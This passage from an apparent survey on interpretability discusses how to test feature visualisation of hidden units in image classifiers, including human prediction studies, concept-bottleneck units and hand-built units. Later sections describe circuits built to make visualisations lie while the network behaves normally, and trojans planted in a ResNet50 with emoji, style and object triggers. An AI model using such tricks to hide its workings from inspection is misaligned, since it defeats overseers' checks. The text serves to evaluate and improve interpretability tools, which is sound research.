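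Each group of 50 participants saw one kind of reference image, except for one group that saw none. The images were generated pictures, photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs with everything blurred except the most important patch. The table compares the main results with those of the earlier experiment. The last two columns give the share of correct predictions with an explanation minus the share without one, which the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls explanation utility.

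| Study | No references | Generated pictures | Photographs | Utility of generated pictures | Utility of photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, first experiment | close to 50% | 82% | 92% | about 32 points | about 42 points |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, covered squares | 60% | 67–68% | 66–67% | 7–8 points | 6–7 points |

People did better than chance even without references, probably because some squares obviously hid the main object. Always choosing the copy whose square covered less of the main object would have scored 63%, as would always choosing the copy whose square hid the plainer area. Generated pictures added only a few points to this, and the mixed and blurred images did no better. Generated pictures should have had a clear advantage in this task if they isolated causes that photographs leave mixed up, but they did not have one.

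The small gain doesn't prove that the pictures lack causal information. Covering a large square is a crude intervention, and for some photographs the two copies activated the channel about equally, which made the choice difficult whatever the references showed. Accuracy tended to rise with the difference in activation between the copies. Carelessness doesn't explain the small gain, because the two lead researchers, who knew the task well, scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the other participants.

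In their 2023 study, Zimmermann and colleagues again asked people to choose between two photographs, this time for 767 units in nine networks. They collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed quality checks. With photographs as references, people scored about 80% for all the networks. Generated pictures helped less in every network for which the researchers made them. They made none for the vision transformers, because no method was generally accepted.

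The scores depended heavily on how extreme the two test photographs were. At first, the researchers used the photographs that activated each unit most and least. They then repeated the experiment on two networks with photographs from the 99th percentile of activation, where about one photograph in a hundred activates the unit more. Although these activations are still strong, accuracy fell almost to chance with generated pictures and also fell sharply with photographs. People had learned to recognise what activates a unit most, but this helped them little with the rest of its range.

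A unit might respond to one thing at the top of its range and to something else further down, which would make the task unfair because the references would show only the first. The researchers looked for separate peaks in the distribution of activations and found a single peak that tapered off smoothly. This makes the possibility less likely, although two features with overlapping ranges of activation would also give a single peak.

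Prediction is the most widely applicable of these references because it covers every hidden unit and needs no names. However, people can choose correctly for a superficial reason. If a unit responds to a wasp's stripes, someone who notices only that the pictures are yellow will often pick the right photograph. Borowski and colleagues report that they were often surprised that participants had identified the correct image, and did not know how participants had done it. The two-photograph task also has the problem that Colin and colleagues found with weakly activating examples, which let people rule out the wrong answer.

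These experiments tested only one family of visualisation methods, whose settings researchers had developed mainly on Inception-V1. They therefore also leave open whether methods that succeed on output units tend to succeed on hidden units.

### Units with a role fixed in advance

Instead of discovering what a hidden unit does, researchers can decide it beforehand. In a concept-bottleneck model, a late hidden layer has one unit for each concept on a list, such as "hooked beak" or "black wing", and the network computes the class from these units alone. Each training photograph has a label for every concept as well as for the class, and the loss adds the errors on both:

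L = −log p_y + λ Σ_k ℓ(c_k, h_k)

Here c_k records whether concept k is present, h_k is the value of its unit, ℓ is the error on that concept, and λ sets the weight of the concept errors. A picture for the "hooked beak" unit should show a hooked beak, and researchers can score it the same way as a picture for an output unit.

A unit trained on concept labels sits in a hidden layer but is trained like an output unit. If someone removed the layers after it, it would be an output of a smaller network. So, as with an output unit, we can't be sure which features it uses, since a "black wing" unit might rely on the shape of a species that always has black wings. These units add a useful test because many concepts are parts rather than whole objects. A generator that draws a complete crow for both "hooked beak" and "black wing" would do well with object classes but fail here, because nobody could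 tell the two pictures apart.

A small classifier attached to a middle layer would be more like an ordinary hidden unit. Researchers could train it to detect one of Broden's parts or textures from the values at a single position, keeping the rest of the network fixed. The classifier would have a named role and a small receptive field, so researchers could test whether a method fills the area around that field with things the classifier cannot respond to.

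Researchers can also write down a unit's rule themselves. Suppose an image is a row of four pixels, each between 0 for black and 1 for white, and a small network computes

a = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

b = max(0, x₃ − x₄)

h = max(0, a + b − 1)

The value a is high if the row brightens between the first two pixels, and b is high if it darkens between the last two. If only one of these edges is present, h is 0. Only the row black, white, white, black gives h its maximum of 1, so h detects a white bar and has exactly one correct picture. A search starting from an even grey would not move, because h is 0 there and stays 0 after any small change.

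The same approach can produce a polysemantic unit. Let g be a second unit that detects the opposite pattern (white, black, black, white), and let the target be the larger of h and g. The target then has two correct pictures, and the researcher can count how often each appears in 100 runs from random starts. The rule that defines a unit has to be a function of the pixels with a usable gradient. Simulated units that copy their values from labels, like those in the 2025 tests of explanation formulas, won't work here because changing a pixel doesn't change the label.

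*Don't trust your eyes* contains built units whose correct pictures are known and whose visualisations are wrong. In one case, the researchers combined Inception-V1's "feather" unit F with another unit D that responds to donuts. They trained a classifier E to output 1 for photographs and 0 for the images that occur during a visualisation search. With a large constant k, the circuit amounts to

A = max(0, D − kE) + max(0, F − k(1 − E))

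For a photograph, E is 1, so the first term is zero and A equals F. During a search, E is 0, so the second term is zero and A equals D. The new unit therefore responds to feathers in photographs, while its visualisation shows a donut. The researchers replaced every unit in the last layer this way, and accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. When they replaced D with a first-layer filter whose weights were a picture of the Mona Lisa, the search produced the Mona Lisa, as the formula for first-layer units predicts.

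Their second construction needs no classifier and works in a hidden layer. They gave each unit an extra term that stays at zero for photographs and becomes active only at the much higher values that a search reaches. Feature visualisation then produced almost the same picture for all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50, and the network's accuracy did not change.

The output-unit check would expose the donut picture at once, because the unit's label is "feather". A changed hidden unit has no such label, so researchers would have to compare its picture with photographs that activate it, or notice that hundreds of units had the same picture. Researchers designed these circuits to deceive, and the circuits are not evidence that training produces anything similar, but they are a demanding test for new methods because the right answer is known.

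### Associations planted in a classifier

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted false associations in a ResNet50 and tested whether people could rediscover them from generated pictures. Such an association is called a trojan, and the feature that sets it off is the trigger. The researchers planted 12 trojans of three types by training the network further on altered data:

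- For four of them, they pasted a small image into photographs and changed the label. A smiley emoji, for example, led to "bullfrog".
- For another four, they changed the style of the whole photograph, for example to the texture of elephant skin, which led to "ice cream".
- For the last four, they only changed the labels of photographs that already contained a certain object. Photographs with a fork became "cicada".

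The pasted images changed the network's answer to the target class in 92–98% of new photographs, the styles did so in 82–100%, and the natural objects in 31–43%. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 2.9 percentage points.

Casper and colleagues tested nine methods. For each trojan, they made 100 pictures with each method and kept the ten that best met the method's own objective. A separate group of 100 people for each method then tried to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. People averaged no more than 50% correct with any method. Allowing for lucky guesses, 50% correct would mean people recognised the trigger in about 43% of cases. No method succeeded on the changes of style.

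Several of the methods were forms of feature visualisation. Two of them maximised the target class's output unit and differed only in how they represented the image. The one that used a Fourier representation did poorly. The other, which used a small network to compute each pixel's colour from its position, was among the best methods. Both visualised the same unit in the same network, so the difference in performance must come from the image prior or from how well the search worked with it.

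A low score here doesn't always mean that a picture is wrong. The "cicada" unit still responds to cicadas, so a search that produces a cicada has found something that activates it. The picture would pass the ordinary output-unit check even if it shows no trace of the fork. Planted triggers are therefore a good way to test whether a method reveals an unexpected cause as well as the expected one.

Casper and colleagues also visualised hidden units in the layer before the output. They doubled each unit's value in turn, measured how much this raised the target class's logit, and made pictures of the ten units with the largest effect. These pictures helped people less than pictures of the output unit. The researchers suggest that the network probably recognises a trigger through a pattern across several units, and that the ten units also respond to many things unrelated to the trigger.

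On their explanation, the pictures of hidden units could be accurate and still not show a fork. The researchers knew which association they had planted but not which hidden units carried it, so they can't tell from the experiment whether a picture is bad or is a good picture of some other feature. To help find out, they could paste the smiley emoji into many photographs and record how much each hidden unit's value changes. If some units rise strongly for the emoji and for little else, the pictures of those units should show the emoji.

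### Whether built-in units resemble ordinary ones

A method that works on deliberately built units may still fail on units that arise from ordinary training. Casper and colleagues warn that planting a trojan tends to create an unusually strong association, so finding one may be much easier than finding a real flaw. They consider trojans triggered by natural objects the most realistic, since any network trained on ImageNet will learn to associate forks with food, and these trojans were also the weakest of the three types.

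Units with named concepts probably also differ from ordinary ones because someone chose each concept for being easy to name. In the *Network Dissection* check, people accepted a description for 76% of the units in conv5 but only 49% of those in conv2. A test that used only built-in concepts would leave out whatever the remaining units do. Zimmermann and colleagues found smooth distributions of activation in 2023, which suggests that many ordinary units respond by degrees, whereas a concept label is either present or absent. This evidence is weak, because a rare concept would add too few high values to form a separate peak.

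Researchers could measure the resemblance by running the same prediction test on both kinds of unit. If people predicted the responses of concept-bottleneck units almost perfectly, but those of ordinary units in the same layer only slightly better than chance, then good pictures of the concept-bottleneck units would be little evidence that the method works on the ordinary ones. Similar scores, especially for photographs from the middle of each unit's range, would make the concept-bottleneck units a much more credible reference.
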